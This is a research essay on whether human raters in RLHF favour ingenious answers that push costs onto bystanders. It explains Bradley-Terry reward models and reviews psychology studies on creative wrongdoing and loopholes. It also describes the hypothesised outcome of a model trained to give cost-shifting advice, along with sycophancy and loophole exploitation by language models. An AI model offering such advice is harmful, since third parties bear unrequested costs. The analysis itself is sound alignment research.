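# Do human raters reward clever solutions that push risk onto bystanders?

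## The question and how rater judgments become model behaviour

Companies train AI chat models partly on human judgments, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones they preferred. Some raters are paid, and others are ordinary users who click on the reply they like. An open question is what happens when an answer is good for the person who asked and bad for somebody else.

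A café owner might ask a model how to get rid of used fryer oil cheaply. One answer is to buy a sealed drum and pay a licensed collector to empty it every month, which is dull advice and costs money. A more ingenious answer is to stir the oil into very hot water with plenty of dish soap and pour it away in small batches after closing. The soap keeps the fat moving long enough to clear the café's own pipe, but the fat then sets in the drain that the café shares with its neighbours. The owner pays only for soap, and if the shared drain later blocks, the neighbours are flooded and probably never learn why.

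Which answer would a rater pick? If raters often picked the soap trick, would a model trained on their choices produce more answers like it?

### What counts as shifting a cost

The soap trick is a cost-shifting solution, meaning it works for the person who asked by moving a cost or risk onto a third party. A third party, or bystander, is someone the solution affects who neither asked for it nor had a say in it. A rough test is whether the solution would still appeal to the person who asked if they had to bear the cost themselves. If the café owner had to pay for any blockage in the shared drain, the trick would be much less appealing and the monthly collector would look like a fair deal.

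Deliberate harm is different because the damage is the aim, whereas the café owner has nothing against the neighbours and would be glad if the drain never blocked. Ordinary competition is different too, although other people lose by it. An applicant who gets a job displaces another applicant, but both entered the same contest on the same terms. The winner was never responsible for bearing the runner-up's loss, while the café was always responsible for getting rid of its oil. Competition and shifting a cost onto others can overlap, as when a café undercuts its rival on price because it saves money by pouring its oil down the drain.

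Bystanders already suffer much of the reported harm from generative AI. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents from two public databases, and two of the researchers coded each one by hand for who was harmed and how. Most of the incidents harmed people who were not using the system. In the largest category, harms to autonomy such as impersonation, the victim was someone other than the user in all but one case.

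The most common cause of those 499 incidents was malicious use, with 198 cases. Many of these were deepfakes, which differ from the fryer-oil example because the harm was deliberate. The closest example of shifting a burden onto others is probably that of several magazines, which received so many poor AI-written submissions that editors could not keep up and closed their online portals. The senders saved themselves the work of writing but gave the editors more to read. Li and colleagues also warn that sensational cases get over-reported, and that databases of single events miss harms that build up slowly, as fat does in a drain. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found the reverse pattern, with most of the harm by far falling on the person dealing directly with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to real differences between generative AI and older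 systems.

### Useful to whom?

In *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity*, the psychologists Perchtold-Stefan, Rietzschel and Baas (2025) separate malevolent creativity from negative creativity. In malevolent creativity, people use original ideas to damage others on purpose, and their example is an inventive way to sabotage a colleague and win a promotion. They use negative creativity for original ideas that do harm through carelessness or without intent, such as an inventive way to skip office work at colleagues' expense. The soap trick is clearly negative creativity.

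Researchers don't always use these terms as consistently as the definitions suggest. *A New Tool to Measure Malevolent Creativity*, which introduced the field's most popular questionnaire, also distinguishes the two by intention. Yet Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues point out that the questionnaire mixes them, because it includes both lies that simplify a problem and ideas for punishing people. *The Social Context of Malevolent Creativity* quotes an older definition of negative creativity that includes both the intent to harm and the pursuit of an "unfair or undeserved advantage". A finding about "dark" creativity may therefore concern spite, selfishness or both, and only the selfish part bears directly on the café.

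A larger gap is that researchers have almost exclusively studied how people come up with harmful ideas. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues say that far less work has looked at how people evaluate such ideas, or whether they endorse them in others. A rater evaluates ideas in this way, since somebody else has had the idea and the rater only has to approve of it.

Raters may approve of clever solutions easily. Zivi, Giancola and colleagues (2025), in *Field dependent-independent cognitive style as a predictor of malevolent creativity*, describe a "benevolence bias", found in both common sense and the scientific literature, that casts creativity as good whatever it produces. The standard definition of creativity does little to correct this. It requires originality and effectiveness, where "effectiveness" covers usefulness, value and fit. Colin (2017), in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition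 of Creativity*, observes that something is effective only relative to some set of goals or values, and the definition leaves open whose. It therefore allows the soap trick to be judged effective by the café owner's goals and a nuisance by those of everyone else on the drain. Colin also quotes the psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger, whose 2012 paper is the usual reference for the definition, as conceding that it "does not say anything about who is to judge each" criterion.

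Philosophers have debated the same point, mostly with examples of torture and murder, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) sets out the main positions. Paisley Livingston holds that a creative product need only be an effective means to its intended end, good or bad. Berys Gaut requires it to be good of its kind, so a new method of torture can be creative if it is good as torture, even if it is not good overall. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird drop even this requirement, holding that an elaborate torture device may be creative even if it kills its victims too quickly to be useful to its maker. On any of these views, a rater who calls the soap trick creative is not mistaken. Any error would lie in inferring that the more creative answer is the better one, and RLHF records only which answer the rater judged better.

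### From comparisons to behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, describes a three-step recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model.

Engineers begin with a language model that has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may produce whatever tends to follow such a sentence on the internet. They then train it on carefully written examples of questions and answers until it reliably responds to requests.

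Next they gather preference data. For a wide range of prompts, raters see two or more answers and mark which is better. The engineers use these records to train a second model, the reward model, whose job is to predict how well raters will like an answer. It is usually a copy of the same language model with a small extra layer, and it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

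P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give each answer an even chance of winning. A lead of one point gives answer A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices. If 70 out of 100 raters preferred the soap trick to the monthly collector, that result by itself would fit best with a reward about 0.85 higher for the trick. The reward model has to fit many such comparisons at once, so it picks up whatever features of a text tend to go with winning, and it can then score answers that no rater has seen.

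In the last step, the language model writes a batch of answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers limit how far the model drifts from its starting point because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective". A model trained hard enough to maximize a proxy will produce answers that score well but aren't what people wanted.

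Current practice is more varied than this. Some developers use direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. RLHF is also now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training. Another part rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. But no program can check whether advice about fryer oil is good, so training on requests like the café owner's still has to use someone's preference as a substitute for correctness.

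The formula has no term for the neighbours, so their flooded basement lowers the reward of the soap trick only to the extent that raters cared about it when they chose. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat this as a general defect. They argue that once a system's decisions affect more than one person, training it becomes a problem of social choice, in which somebody must decide how to combine the preferences of people who want different things. RLHF pools the raters' comparisons and largely sidesteps that decision. In their mathematics, each person has a separate utility function and social welfare is a weighted sum of them, which allows a designer to maximise the total while capping the harm to any individual or group. This scheme requires knowing what each affected person prefers, and in the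 café example nobody asked the neighbours.

Research on AI assistants has only begun to look at bystanders. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were designed around one user but came to affect someone else. It defines a non-user as a person who does not operate the assistant but is drawn in through its information, its sensors, or its outputs and actions. Across the 118 risks it identifies, people involved only indirectly filled 23 of 123 coded roles, and the rest were filled by people who also used the assistant or dealt with it directly. Researchers had built or tested remedies for only 32 of the risks. Much of this literature concerns privacy and shared accounts. None of the review's five routes to involvement matches the café case, where the assistant gives advice and the user acts on it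 in a way that leaves a neighbour worse off.

### Four links

For RLHF to produce a model with a taste for soap tricks, four things have to be true:

1. Raters like ingenuity, and tend to prefer a clever answer to a plain one that does the same job.
2. Raters miss the third party's cost, or notice it and give it too little weight.
3. The reward model learns this pattern and gives high scores to clever cost-shifting answers on new requests.
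4. Training amplifies the pattern, so that the finished model offers such answers more often than it did before.

No known study tests the whole chain. The evidence comes from related cases, each of which bears on one or two links, and if any link fails, the effect will not occur. The effect could even be reversed. If raters enjoy a clever answer but penalise it heavily once they think of the bystanders, the reward model will learn to score such answers lower, and training will make them rarer.

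Raters may click the same answer because they missed a risk to bystanders or because they gave it little weight. A rater who never thought about where the drain leads needs to be told, while one who thought about it and didn't care needs a different question or a different rule. The click may also not express a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever cues they see, especially in judgments about values. In the café case, those cues are a request from the owner and two answers addressed to the owner. In the paper's analysis of two RLHF datasets, dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

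Random inconsistency would mostly average out over thousands of comparisons, but a leaning that raters share would remain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a proposal for auditing the effects of strain on raters, points out that its mechanism applies to any systematic shift in preference labels, whatever the source. A shared liking for clever tricks would be such a shift. The mechanism also applies when a model does the judging, as now happens with a growing share of preference data. A habit in the judge's own answers can enter the labels and pass to the next model with no human rater involved. The question of whether preference training magnifies a shared leaning has a well-studied parallel in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or affirm the user more than the facts or the user's conduct deserve. The nearest evidence on the liking for ingenuity itself comes from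 experiments on creative theft, which did not involve AI assistants.

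## Creative theft and malware: are ingenious wrongs judged more leniently?

An ingenious jewel heist may seem less wrong to people than a smash-and-grab raid that takes the same jewels. Wiltermuth, Vincent and Gino tested this idea in six studies, reported in *Creativity in unethical behavior attenuates condemnation and breeds social contagion* (2017). Most of the studies kept the wrong roughly the same and varied how inventive it was. If people judge the inventive version less harshly, their liking for ingenuity is affecting their moral judgment, and the same could happen to a rater who reads about the soap trick.

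### Two opposite predictions

Wiltermuth and colleagues expected leniency because of the halo effect, the tendency of one good quality to raise judgments of unrelated ones. People admire creativity and take it as a sign of competence, which may lead them to judge the rest of the act, including its morality, more favourably. The researchers also suggest that striking ingenuity may distract people from the wrong. Distracted people may not notice the harm at all, whereas people influenced by a halo notice it but mind it less.

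The researchers expected people to judge clever wrongs more leniently only when the harm was small or easy to overlook. People can enjoy the cleverness when the damage is slight, but great damage strongly suggests that the wrongdoer doesn't care about others, and people's reaction to it should outweigh any admiration.

The paper also sets out the opposite prediction, that ingenious wrongs are judged more harshly, which is about as easy to defend. Designing an elaborate fraud takes more effort than grabbing cash, so the fraudster may seem more determined to do wrong, and people generally judge intended wrongs more harshly. The details of the soap trick could make it look worse for this reason, since an adviser who specifies small batches after closing time seems to know that the oil will cause trouble. Cleverness might also make no difference, because people forming an impression of someone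 give more weight to morality than to competence.

### A fifty-dollar theft

In Study 1, 247 master's students at an American law school read about Pat, a cashier at a large store. A customer pays $50 in cash and leaves. In one version, Pat opens the till and takes the money. In the other, Pat records a fake return of the goods before taking the money.

The students rated the fake refund as slightly less unethical than the plain theft, at 6.42 against 6.71 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.008). They also recommended a milder punishment for it, 5.01 against 5.65, a moderate difference by the usual standards of psychology. Most of the participants had practised or taught law for at least two years, so experience with wrongdoing evidently didn't remove the effect.

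The students rated both thefts close to the top of the scale for wrongness, with Pat's fake refund only slightly lower than the plain theft. They rated the fake refund 3.27 out of 7 for creativity, below the middle of the scale, and the plain theft 2.39. Since neither theft seemed very creative to them, a truly ingenious one might have produced a larger effect or a different one.

The two stories also differ in the risk to bystanders. In the plain version, Pat escapes detection because several cashiers use the same till, so suspicion could fall on innocent colleagues. In the refund version, the theft is hidden among the day's many returns. Perhaps the students judged the plain theft more harshly partly because it put Pat's colleagues at risk of blame. If so, they were showing concern for bystanders, which is nearly the opposite of rewarding clever solutions that put them at risk. However,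 the fake refund adds a false record to the theft, which should have made it look worse, and the experiment can't separate these influences.

### Malware with more or less harm

Study 2 varied the harm as well as the creativity. The researchers recruited 419 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The participants read about Paul, whose software emails fake traffic tickets that seem to come from the local police. Anyone who opens the link lets hidden code onto their computer.

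In the ordinary version, the tickets contain real street names and speed limits, while in the ingenious version the program uses GPS data to catch drivers and the tickets quote their actual speeds. The text also explicitly describes the program as taking a lot of effort and either "great creativity" or "no creativity". In the low-harm condition, Paul sells the data to marketing firms and the code does no significant harm, while in the high-harm condition the code invades victims' privacy and damages their computers. Nobody pays a fake fine in any version.

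| | Low harm, ordinary | Low harm, ingenious | High harm, ordinary | High harm, ingenious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 78 | 163 | 88 | 69 |
| Unethicality (0–100) | 82.18 | 75.57 | 86.06 | 89.30 |
| Deserved punishment (1–9) | 7.56 | 7.49 | 8.20 | 8.36 |
| Willingness to do the same (1–9) | 2.03 | 2.62 | 1.94 | 1.59 |

When harm was low, participants rated the ingenious malware 6.6 points less unethical than the ordinary malware (p = 0.029). When harm was high, they rated it 3.2 points more unethical, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.296). The effect of ingenuity differed significantly between the two levels of harm (p = 0.026), which supports the researchers' prediction. Participants' willingness to do the same followed a similar pattern, although the increase under low harm just missed the 0.05 significance cutoff (p = 0.052).

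Punishment didn't follow the pattern. People wanted almost the same penalty for ingenious and ordinary malware at both levels of harm. Any forecast about raters should therefore be more cautious, because a person may consider a wrong a little less bad without treating it any differently, and a rater has to act on a judgment by choosing an answer.

The low-harm and high-harm texts also differ in motive, not just in the amount of harm. In the low-harm text Paul wants data to sell, whereas in the high-harm text he sends out the code "in order to cause problems and trouble for others". His motive therefore changes from self-interest to malice, or from negative to malevolent creativity. If malice cancelled the leniency, people might still be lenient towards a large harm that nobody intended. They might then judge the café owner leniently however badly the drain floods, because the owner means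 the neighbours no harm.

Participants thought even the low-harm malware was harmful. Although they had read that it caused no significant harm, they rated its harmfulness 6.01 out of 9, compared with 7.63 for the high-harm version. The leniency therefore appeared among people who thought the victims had suffered to some degree.

The two programs also differ in more than ingenuity. The ingenious one emails its tickets to people it has caught speeding, and it quotes their true speeds. Some readers may have felt that these victims partly deserved the trouble, or that the emails were less of a lie. But the program also tracks people's movements, which might have made it seem worse.

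The group sizes are also odd. Random assignment in equal shares would have put about 100 people in each group, and chance would produce groups this uneven far less than once in a billion attempts. The researchers excluded 21 people who had misread the unethicality scale, but that is too few to account for the imbalance, which the paper doesn't explain. The imbalance matters little if the survey software simply showed one version more often, but if people dropped out of some versions more than others, the groups may contain different kinds of people.

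People who read about ingenious, high-harm malware were about 39 years old on average, against 34 in the other groups, and fewer were men. Older people and women judged the malware more harshly in this study. A rough calculation from the published correlations suggests that these differences could account for about a fifth of the apparent effect of harm on leniency. That is a modest share, but the evidence for the effect was already borderline.

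The paper reports the same test value, F = 4.974, for unethicality and for willingness to do the same. Even if this is a copying error, it matters little, because recalculating from the published averages gives about 4.97 for the first outcome and 5.02 for the second. The paper also seems to have swapped two averages for how deliberate the malware appeared. Going by its table, people saw the ingenious program as slightly more deliberate than the ordinary one, 8.33 against 8.13 out of 9 (p = 0.054). This is weak evidence for the rival account, in which people take ingenuity as a sign of intent.

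### What people believe about cleverness and wrongdoing

Study 3 used nearly the same story, with a programmer called Paulina, and the main analysis covered 245 people. This time everyone read that nobody had to pay the fake fines, and the researchers asked how harmful the malware seemed instead of varying the harm. They varied whether Paulina sent out the code on a whim or after carefully considering the consequences.

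This study found the clearest leniency of the six. Participants rated the ingenious malware 68.57 out of 100 for unethicality and the ordinary malware 78.33 (p < 0.001). They also thought somewhat better of Paulina's character when her program was ingenious, and recommended a milder punishment (6.67 against 7.27 out of 9). Her deliberation made no reliable difference, although the researchers had predicted that forethought would remove the gap between ingenious and ordinary malware. If anything, the gap was wider when she had thought carefully (11 points against 8).

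In Study 2, leniency about unethicality depended on the level of harm, but leniency in punishment showed no such dependence. In Study 3, ingenuity reduced the recommended punishment only among people who saw relatively little harm, while the reduction in unethicality didn't depend reliably on how much harm they saw. Wiltermuth and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Study 3 measured harm instead of manipulating it. That is possible, but willingness to copy was the only one of the three outcomes that depended on harm in both studies. The evidence that people judge ingenious wrongs more leniently is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so only when harm is low.

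Gino's own popular account of the research, *Dazzled by Creativity* in Scientific American, fits the low-harm claim poorly. She uses the example of Frank Abagnale, the forger and impostor whose story became the film *Catch Me If You Can*. She calls his crimes "dangerous and harmful" and points out that his forged cheques put bank tellers' jobs in danger, but she says his creativity still earned him respect. The tellers were bystanders, and on the paper's theory serious harm to them should have spoiled the admiration. Perhaps it didn't because audiences were watching Abagnale and hardly thought about the tellers.

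The two malware studies offer some evidence on whether people miss a harm or discount it. Participants in Study 3 found the ingenious program just as harmful as the ordinary one, and ingenuity had no reliable effect on perceived harm in Study 2. Participants therefore seem to have noticed the damage but minded it less. This favours a halo over distraction, at least when the story describes the victims. A rater reading about fryer oil gets no description of the neighbours and has to think of them unprompted.

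Study 3 also tested whether people know that ingenuity sways them. After judging the version they had read, participants imagined the other one, either a highly ingenious program with real speeding data or a run-of-the-mill one, and rated the behaviour and Paulina's character again. Finally, they were asked directly whether her actions would be less unethical if the program were creative, and whether creativity makes unethical behaviour less unethical.

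Participants answered the direct questions with a firm no, averaging 2.22 on a scale where 1 meant "definitely not". The paper describes this scale both as having seven points and as running up to 9, but the reported test fits a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. Yet after considering both versions, participants still rated the ingenious one slightly more leniently (71.00 against 74.51), though this gap could be chance (p = 0.081). They also rated Paulina's character as slightly less poor in the ingenious version (5.10 against 5.29), and the evidence for that gap was stronger (p = 0.021).

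Wiltermuth and colleagues conclude that people reject the principle that creativity excuses a wrong when it is stated in the abstract, but follow it to some degree in a particular case. The evidence that they follow it is weak. The comparison covers only 157 of the 245 participants, for reasons the paper doesn't give, and some participants probably kept their second rating close to the first to seem consistent. The rejection also wasn't universal. People more inclined to accept the principle judged the malware less harshly, so some of the leniency may be a considered opinion.

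For RLHF, the size of the gap is probably more useful than the question of awareness. Judgments of the two versions differed by almost 10 points when each person saw one version, but by only 3.5 when each person considered both. Raters who compare two answers are closer to the second situation, known as joint evaluation. Research on indirect harm also contrasts joint with separate evaluation. If the smaller figure is a better guide, side-by-side comparison may already remove much of the leniency. Telling raters not to excuse harm because it is clever would also give most of them a rule they already accept.

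### Remembered misdeeds and a rigged quiz

In Studies 4 and 5, people judged their own behavior. In Study 4, 132 online participants described a time when they had broken or bypassed rules, and some of them were asked for a time when they had done so "creatively". Participants whose prompt included that one extra word rated their behavior as less unethical (4.51 out of 7 against 5.17, p = 0.025). But participants chose which misdeed to describe, and the request for creative rule-breaking may well have led them to choose milder and funnier stories. Independent coders' ratings of each story's creativity didn't predict how unethical participants thought their behavior was.

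All the participants in Study 5 recalled a creative breach of a moral rule, and 290 of them gave usable answers. Those who rated their own misdeed as more creative tended to judge it less unethical, whether it had done much harm or little. The correlation was weak, and it could equally mean that people who feel fine about a misdeed remember it as clever.

Study 6 is more interesting because it measured what people did. The researchers put 216 MBA students into groups of three and added an actor who posed as a fourth student. The members took turns as quizmaster, teaching the others from an information sheet for five minutes and then reading out multiple-choice questions. A correct answer earned money for both the person who gave it and the quizmaster.

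The actor always took the first turn. In a third of the groups, the actor played honestly. In another third, the actor proposed that the quizmaster smile after reading the correct option, and then did so. In the remaining groups, the actor proposed a code in which the position of the question card showed the answer: upper left for option A, lower left for option B and so on. The researchers then checked whether the students cheated in the same way when their own turns came.

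Only one of the 72 students in the honest groups cheated, compared with 29 of 72 (40%) in the groups with the smile and 45 of 72 (62.5%) in the groups with the card code. The difference between the two methods was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017). Students in the card groups also reported less guilt and slightly higher self-esteem than those in the smile groups, and they rated the cheating actor as more ethical (5.57 out of 7, compared with 4.38).

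These differences are large, but they are hard to attribute to creativity. A separate sample of about 100 people rated the card code only slightly more creative than the smile (4.76 versus 4.36 out of 7). The code may just be a better way to cheat, because it is silent, looks natural and doesn't require anyone to smile on cue. The recording method may also have widened the gap. The actor, who knew which trick the group had learned, noted who cheated and left out cases where the intention was unclear. A signalling smile is easily mistaken for good humour, so some people who cheated by smiling may not have been counted.

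The result also doesn't support the proposed mechanism. If a halo led students to copy the card code, their view of the actor's ethics should help explain the copying, but the researchers found no sign that it did. The students may have copied the trick because it worked and thought well of its inventor for separate reasons. A rater could likewise pick the soap trick because it looks cheap and practical, without any special fondness for ingenuity.

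### Who collected the data

Francesca Gino, the third author, lost her tenure at Harvard in May 2025 after an internal investigation found that her research on lying and cheating rested on falsified data (Carapezza, 2025, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*). Gino denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 a judge dismissed all eight of her claims against Harvard without deciding whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). She has since asked him to reconsider one claim, and *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) reports that there is no final judgment yet. It dates the papers at issue to 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, so the 2017 paper on creative wrongdoing is not among them.

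However, Gino wrote the closely related 2014 paper with Scott Wiltermuth, the first author of the 2017 paper, and it reported that dishonesty makes people more creative. In *Data Falsificada (Part 3)*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) examined the data from one of the 2014 paper's experiments. The file was almost perfectly sorted, but 13 participants recorded as cheaters had creativity scores that were out of order. When the bloggers replaced those scores with values that fitted the order, the link between cheating and creativity was no longer significant. They wrote that, as far as they knew, none of Gino's co-authors had helped to collect the data. The journal later retracted the paper at Harvard's request (Fortune, 2023).

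Six of Gino's other collaborators then set out to establish who had gathered the data in the rest of her work. Bazerman, Minson and colleagues explain in *About 'Many Co-Authors'* that they contacted 143 co-authors of 138 papers and asked about each study. The project posts the answers without checking them.

Wiltermuth and Lynne Vincent told Many Co-Authors that Gino had conducted Study 1 of the 2017 paper and collected the written responses in Study 4. Wiltermuth collected the data for Studies 2, 3 and 5, and his research assistants coded the responses in Study 4. Vincent collected the data for Study 6. Wiltermuth reported that the data needed to reproduce Studies 1 and 4 were not available.

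None of this shows that anyone altered the data in Studies 1 and 4, but outsiders can't check them, so it seems prudent to set both studies aside. The paper by Wiltermuth and colleagues has no known retraction or direct replication, and an index entry for it updated in March 2025 carries no retraction notice. Without the law students and the store theft, the experimental evidence of leniency towards other people comes from one malware story, told twice, and from students' opinions of an actor in a quiz. The clear gap in Study 3 is still some evidence, but it is a single result from a confounded story, and nobody is known to have repeated it with a different wrong.

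### From wrongdoers to advice

These experiments resemble a rater's situation in some respects. The low-harm malware does a small, diffuse harm to strangers, as a little oil in a shared drain does to everyone who uses it. Most of the participants were onlookers who, like a paid rater, neither gained nor lost from the wrong. The victims were anonymous, as the café's neighbours are in the owner's request. Wiltermuth and colleagues warn that the leniency might disappear if the victims were identifiable, and that people might even judge ingenious wrongs more harshly if the ingenuity made the harm look more intended.

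But the participants knew that somebody had stolen or spread malware, and the researchers asked them directly how unethical it was. A rater comparing two pieces of advice about fryer oil may never consider whether either is unethical. Ingenuity could also influence the rater without a halo effect, because a clever way of saving money is a merit in an answer about saving money. However, judging something less unethical doesn't mean approving of it, and even the ingenious thief and programmer scored well above the middle of the unethicality scale.

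The comparison is also different. In the theft and malware cases, an ingenious wrong is compared with a plain one of about the same size, whereas the café's rater chooses between an ingenious wrong and a dull but honest alternative. A lenient rater could prefer the soap trick to a cruder way of dumping oil and still rank it below the monthly collector.

Only the quiz included an honest option. Students who saw the actor use the card code rated the actor as cleverer than students who saw the actor play honestly did (5.44 against 4.68 out of 7), but as less ethical (5.57 against 6.06). The students who saw the cheating stood to earn money from it, so they were more like users rating advice that helps them than like paid raters. Nobody asked them which quizmaster was better overall, so we don't know whether the extra cleverness would have made up for the dishonesty.

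## Clever aggression and bent rules: do people approve, or only forgive?

Participants in the malware studies were lenient towards the ingenious program but had little wish to copy it. A rater who picks the soap trick does more than excuse it, because the choice encourages more answers like it.

### Admiring, laughing and wanting

In 2024, fraudsters in Los Angeles dressed as bears, damaged cars and tried to collect the insurance money. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues mention the case as an example of the attention that inventive wrongdoing attracts. Someone who hears about it might admire the idea, find it funny or want the scheme to succeed. People often have one of these responses without the others. Many would laugh at the costumes, but few would want the insurer's other customers to pay for the damage through higher premiums.

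One rater might choose the soap trick because it shows a good grasp of chemistry, another because it is more fun to read than advice about a sealed drum, and another because they think the café should do it. The reward model learns from the same click in each case. If most raters choose such answers because they are amusing, the finished model may recommend things that raters enjoyed reading about but never wanted anyone to do.

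People do give harmful acts credit for creativity. In a 2014 study by David Cropley and colleagues, summarised by Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues, laypeople rated ambiguous acts and violent illegal acts as more creative than non-violent illegal ones. This is evidence of admiration at most, since a person can call a violent crime creative and be appalled by it. It is also unclear how people would rate the soap trick. They might class it with the ambiguous acts if they are unsure whether it is wrong, but with the lower-rated non-violent crimes if they know it breaks the local drainage rules.

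### Plain and creative aggression

Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues asked about all three responses in a pilot study described in the same review. They wrote plain and creative versions of 46 aggressive acts. In one plain version, someone steals a roommate's diary and uses the secrets for blackmail. In the creative version, the blackmailer gets the secrets from a therapy chatbot that is supposedly there to help the roommate. Twenty-one people rated the 92 versions in random order.

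| What people rated | Creative version compared with plain | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | higher | 2.83 |
| Surprise | higher | 1.82 |
| Humour | higher | 1.79 |
| Likelihood of sharing it on social media | higher | 1.35 |
| Likelihood of liking it on social media | higher | 1.21 |
| Endorsement | higher | 0.56 |
| Severity of short-term consequences | lower | 0.55 |
| Mental harm | no reliable difference | 0.08 |
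| Physical harm | no reliable difference | 0.07 |

The effect size d is the average gap between the two versions, divided by a measure of spread. Judging by the reported p-values, that measure is how much the gap varied between raters. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a d of 0.56 means that about seven in ten people endorsed the creative versions more than the plain ones, and a d of 1.35 means that about nine in ten were more likely to share them.

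The creative versions gained much more in humour, liking and sharing than in endorsement. People seem to press "like" partly because something entertained them. When ordinary chatbot users click to approve a reply, their click may also be closer to a social-media like than to a considered recommendation.

Twenty-one raters are enough to detect large, consistent differences, such as those in humour and sharing, but estimates of the smaller effects are very uncertain. By a rough calculation, the true effect on endorsement could be anywhere from negligible (0.1) to large (1.0). The endorsement result (p = 0.019) would also not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing nine ratings at once, whereas the liking and sharing results would be.

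The finding that people saw equal harm in both versions is just as uncertain. By the same calculation, perceived mental harm could have been up to about 0.5 lower for the creative acts, a difference nearly as large as the measured effect on endorsement. People may therefore have endorsed the creative versions a little more because they seemed a little less harmful. The lower ratings for short-term consequences fit this explanation, although they could also be a halo effect.

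An effect size also doesn't show how high the ratings were. People may have disapproved of both versions but less strongly of the creative one, which would again be leniency, not approval. The pairs also differ in more than creativity. The diary story involves theft and the chatbot story involves deception, and some people may mind theft more. Since everyone rated both kinds of act, some may also have guessed what the researchers expected.

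Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues call the results preliminary, and as of December 2025 they were running a large preregistered study. It also measures dark personality traits, negative emotion and moral disengagement (the ways people talk themselves out of guilt). Even a clear result would apply to deliberate attacks, not to harm caused as a side effect.

### Obeying the letter of a request

Some clever wrongs follow the wording of a rule. If the café's lease forbids pouring fat down the drain, the owner could argue that soapy water isn't fat. Psychologists who study loopholes ask how people judge someone who does what was said instead of what was meant. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) examines the same behaviour in AI models, which is a separate question from how people judge it.

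Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, gave 55 adults short stories in which a child obeyed a parent's request, refused it or found a loophole, such as putting a tablet down as told but continuing to look at it. Participants expected the loophole to get the child into less trouble than refusing, by about two-thirds of a point on a scale from 0 to 3. They also expected the parent to be less upset and more amused. In a separate survey of 260 parents, some said that their children's loopholes made them laugh, and attributed them to "added brainpower". Children also expect loopholes to cause less trouble than refusal, according to *Learning Loopholes*, which reports four studies with 733 participants.

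Parents may be lenient because they are fond of their children and a tablet does little damage. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) tested whether the leniency persists when the loophole is morally wrong. They gave 360 adults stories about other adults. Half read neutral stories, and half read stories with a moral violation. In a neutral story, Omar's housemate tells him not to bounce balls in the kitchen, so he bounces his basketball in the living room. In a moral story, Finn has taken a parcel from a neighbour's porch. When a friend tells him to put it back, he does, then takes a different one.

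In the neutral stories, participants expected a loophole to cause 1.1 points less trouble than open refusal and to be 1.1 points funnier, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the moral stories, the difference in trouble was only 0.25 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.18), and loopholes were no longer funnier than refusal. The neighbour is a bystander to the exchange between Finn and his friend, so at least one of these stories resembles the café case. A later version of *Skirting the Sacred* adds an experiment with 453 people on blame, permissibility and offence, in which loopholes again excused less in moral contexts.

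This suggests that cleverness does little to soften judgments once people see a moral wrong. That finding doesn't fit easily with the pilot study, in which people found blackmail funnier when it was creative. But Finn's swap is a simple trick and the chatbot scheme is elaborate, so people may have had more to admire in the pilot. The questions also differed. Participants in the loophole studies predicted how annoyed or amused the person who made the request would be, so they may have found Finn's swap funny themselves while expecting his friend not to.

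In their second study, Parece and colleagues asked 150 people whether a loophole or a refusal would cause more trouble. Their published regression implies that people picked the refusal about 85% of the time in the neutral stories and about 68% of the time in the moral ones, although separate ratings of the moral stories had shown no reliable difference between the two. This result went against the researchers' idea that people might consider a moral loophole even worse than defiance.

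That result gives reason to doubt that comparing answers side by side will remove leniency. In the malware study, people who considered both versions rated them almost equally, but the rating format allowed them to do so. People who must choose one option can't report that both are about equally bad, so even a slight preference decides the choice. RLHF usually forces such choices. If raters preferred one answer to another in 68% of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula would give it a reward about 0.75 points higher, even if most raters thought the two were about equally bad.

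People can condemn a loophole and still say that it breaks no rule. Parece and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Ivar Hannikainen and co-workers in which participants judged acts that kept to the letter of a law but defeated its purpose. The participants found such acts morally blameworthy but thought they complied with the law. A rater who checks the soap trick against the wording of the lease may therefore pass it, but might object if asked whether it was fair to the neighbours.

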